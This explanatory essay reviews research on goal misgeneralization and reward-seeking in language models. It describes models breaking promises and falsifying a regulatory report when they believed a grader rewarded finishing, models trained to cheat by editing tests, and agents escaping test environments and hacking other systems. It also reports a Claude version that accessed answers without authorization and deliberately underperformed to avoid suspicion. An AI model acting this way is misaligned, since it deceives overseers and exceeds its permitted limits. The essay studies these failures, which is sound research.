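Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample conversations. In each one, a user asks for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks for the unknown values one at a time before it answers. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, so the samples fit at least three rules:

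| Rule | Questions with 0 unknowns | With 1 | With 2 | With 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask for each unknown, then answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions, then answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, but ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher behaved roughly as the last rule predicts. The instructions in its prompt were to give the value once all the variables were known. It handled expressions with one and three unknowns correctly, but when the user typed "Evaluate 6 + 2", it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user typed 6.

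This is goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues' definition, because Gopher could do the sum but instead did well at a different task, asking the user something before answering. But a habit explains the behaviour just as well. In all ten samples the line after the user's request is a question, and a model that continues the pattern will begin with one. The two explanations predict different behaviour when there is an obstacle to asking, such as the user saying in advance that they will answer no questions. Only an agent that wanted to ask would look for a way round it. The experiment varied only the number of unknowns, so it doesn't show whether Gopher had a goal or a habit.

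Gopher also learned its rule from the prompt, without any change to the network. One more example in the prompt, with no unknowns, might have corrected the rule.

The other case is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. It gave an informative answer to a harmful question, although its developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues call this only a possible case of goal misgeneralization. It would not be one if the people who rated the model's answers in training had favoured informative answers even to harmful questions, because the model would then have learned correctly from faulty feedback.

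### Training that selects among ready-made policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that correct feedback can leave a language model with bad behaviour elsewhere. They built the problem into Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with about a billion parameters, using a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions under the two labels were identical.

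The researchers first trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. Each character gives its name at the start of every answer, so an observer can see which one the model is imitating. After 1,500 examples, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. They rewarded correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On the same questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because Alice refuses those. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob and refused everything labelled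 A.

The mathematics is simple if the characters themselves stay fixed and training changes only how often each appears. Let *w* be a character's share of the answers and *r* its average reward in training. Each character has an adjustable score η that determines its share, and training changes the score at the rate

dη/dt = w · (r − average reward)

If Alice gets 60% of the A questions right and Bob refuses them all, the average reward at the start is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. How Alice handles B questions doesn't enter this calculation, so training has no effect on it.

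Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with six labels and 20 characters. Each character answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on questions labelled A, D and F selected the one character that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% on those labels and dropped to zero on B, C and E.

In another version the labels were years. One character answered questions up to 2024, another up to 2025 and a third up to 2026. At first the model mostly acted as the 2024 character. After training on 2025 questions, it acted as the 2025 character 81% of the time, and after training on 2026 questions, it acted as the 2026 character 96% of the time. It never answered a question labelled 2027. The experiment was meant to represent developers who keep retraining a model on its most recent work, and who might fix the past year's failures each time without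 preventing new ones the following year.

In the year experiment, no character in the mixture answered 2027 questions, so training could not make one more common, and the result could hardly have been different. A more natural model would also contain a policy that ignores the label and answers everything. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when several policies earn the top reward, training widens the lead of whichever was most common at the start. If the policy that ignores labels were initially twice as common as Alice, training on label A would favour it, and the intended behaviour would carry over to label B. The outcome depends on which policies a model has before reinforcement learning starts, and the researchers chose those by hand in these experiments.

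Refusing to answer is also a poor example of skilful pursuit of a wrong goal. A closer example is a variant in which the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one, so it has to work out the right answer to avoid it. Training on one label again worsened performance on the other. The effect also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the artificial labels.

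None of this requires planning, because the characters are fixed reactions to a label, much like the routines in Barnett's switch-case agent. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as proof that such failures can exist, not as an estimate of how often they arise, and they found it difficult to remove all the artificial features at once.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores a language model's work. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two tendencies look identical, just as seeking red objects looks like seeking doors when every door is red. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking and describe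 a way to measure it.

The researchers changed what the model believes about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed to match. Stating the claim in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or treat it as a test. They instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that assume the claim is true. The documents describe only what the grader and others prefer, not how any AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

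One belief at a time turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

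gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and users don't − rate of *f* when users want *f* and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The other party could also be OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law about code, which is a control that should have little effect.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. For each version they made 36 retrained copies, covering every pair of parties and three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts without the grader, such as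 users against leadership. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on two other kinds of task.

Quotation marks don't matter much, but honesty does. In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues gave the copies opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task, with OpenAI's leadership wanting the other. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

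| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model could escape trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. In one run, the late version's reasoning noted that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but also that the grader would check only whether the code passed its tests. The model then broke the promise without telling anyone.

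The design resembles the experiment on rats and spoiled food. Adams and Dickinson changed how much a rat valued its food without letting it learn anything new about the lever, and Højmark and colleagues changed what a model expected to earn reward without showing it what to do. A pure habit should persist after such a change. The behaviour of the later version of o3 did not, so it looks more like goal-directed action than habit. However, long practice made Adams's rats less sensitive to the value of the result, while further training left o3 more sensitive to beliefs about its reward.

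The trend might instead arise because later versions absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so are more likely to recall them. The researchers examined several such explanations and concluded that none was adequate. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

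A further check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for code that passed tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents did not mention the cheating methods, so the models had apparently learned something broader than specific ways to cheat.

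All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The version that OpenAI released may behave differently.

### Is reward-seeking a wrong goal or a well-taught one?

Goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback in training. Redwood's models don't meet that condition, because their training rewarded cheating. What they learned generalized far, from editing test files to siding with the grader about coding style.

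The o3 case is harder to classify. Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewards finishing. It may have learned in training that finishing is rewarded. If the grader had sometimes rewarded dishonest shortcuts, the feedback was flawed. If the grader had rewarded only honest work, the model learned to pursue high scores rather than honest work, and the invented documents made the difference visible. The results do not show which happened.

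*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that even a perfect grader would not remove the problem. A model that pursues the grader's approval has nothing to guide it where there is no grader, or where the grader no longer has power over it. Friedl and colleagues give this a formal basis by proving that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty.

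Reward-seeking is also an unusual kind of wrong goal because it can produce almost any behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agent always ran to the right. A model that seeks reward will be honest where it expects honesty to be rewarded and dishonest where it doesn't, so a good result on a safety test may only mean that it recognised the test. Why the model seeks reward matters less for that result. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid being changed, because both would do what the grader rewards while they were being observed.

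### Why more varied training may not help

Moving the coin around during training fixed the CoinRun agent's behavior, because going right no longer earned full reward. Varying the tasks is unlikely to fix reward-seeking, because doing what the grader rewards earns reward on every task.

More varied training might even make matters worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

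Training in varied environments can favor reward-seeking over habits that each work in only one environment. Suppose, hypothetically, that training has 12 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in it. Reward-seeking succeeds in every environment and starts with a weight of 1. Each environment also has its own habit, which succeeds only there and starts at 100. If all 12 rounds use the same environment, reward-seeking and that environment's habit both double 12 times, so the habit stays 100 times as common. If each round uses a different environment, each habit doubles only once, to 200, while reward-seeking doubles 12 times, to 4,096, and becomes about 20 times as common as any one habit.

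The same arithmetic applies to every strategy that works everywhere, including sincerely trying to do what the user wants. Variety in training is therefore a reason to expect general goals instead of narrow habits, but it doesn't by itself favour the wrong general goal. Which general goal the model learns depends on how common each one is at the start of training and on how often the grader rewards something users don't want, because each such mistake favours reward-seeking over sincerely trying to help.

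A trait can also spread without helping to earn reward at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in average trait = covariance of weight and trait / average weight

Here an attempt's weight is how strongly training promotes it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and five succeed. Four of the successes and one of the failures contain flattery, so flattery appears in half of all attempts. If training doubles the weight of the successes, flattery's share rises to 9 parts in 15, or 60%, even though the grader did not score it. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning. A developer who gives correct feedback about the task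 may therefore still change the model's other behaviour.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In December 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. In September, it had cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a model after safety tests and that the model had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

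Such incidents show skill outside the expected setting, but they are weak evidence about goals. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, says the agent in OpenAI's July case was taking part in a test of its hacking ability. OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions for the test, and the agent broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that goes too far in a hacking test may still be pursuing the task it was given, with too little regard for the task's limits.

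The case would be different if the agent had pursued something that did not serve its task. An agent with a stable wrong goal should keep pursuing it when the task changes. For example, an agent that wanted access to other computers for its own sake would look for it while writing a report or booking a flight, and would continue after completing its task. An agent that was only over-eager to complete its task should stop seeking access once the task is done, or when it can finish the task more easily by permitted means.

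Flawed feedback would show up in the training records. If training had often rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, the agent would be extending what it had learned to do, and better feedback should reduce the behaviour. The three explanations can overlap, since flawed feedback could produce over-eagerness or a lasting wrong goal. Knowing that an agent exceeded its limits isn't enough to tell which of them apply.

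Some other incidents suggest more specifically that models act with evaluation in mind. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a version of Claude Mythos that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model aiming only to finish its task would not have needed that precaution. The same paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is better evidence than a transcript could give that thoughts about the grader influence what a model does.

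### Intended behaviour that carries over

The trend in o3 may not occur in other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum writer vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or that training on the invented documents did not work. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, since they had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

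The original Kimi K2.5 is a capable model, yet it also showed almost no preference for the grader on coding style, with a gap of 2 points. Capable models therefore don't always seek reward in this way. Intended behaviour can also carry over to new situations. Developers have found that rewarding truthfulness and similar traits in realistic situations improves a model's behaviour on many tests outside those situations. However, a model seeking reward might also improve on those tests if it could tell that they were tests. The result would be more reassuring if the improvement persisted after a change in the model's beliefs about what its graders reward.

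Another objection is that many failures are too erratic to reflect a goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that works only for the known test cases. It calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent", but says it increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluation. If a lapse disappears when the agent tries again, as many of the omitted steps in the simulated cockpit did, it is poor evidence of a wrong goal.

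If all the runs are treated as attempts at the same task, the promise test gives a rough estimate of how often that would happen. When the early version of o3 believed that its grader rewarded finishing, it kept its promise in 60% of runs, so most of its failures would not have recurred on a second attempt. The late version kept its promise in only 13% of runs, so most of its failures would have recurred. But when the late version believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise in just 9% of runs, and it would nearly always have kept it on a second attempt. A tester who saw only those runs would have taken the broken promises for occasional lapses.
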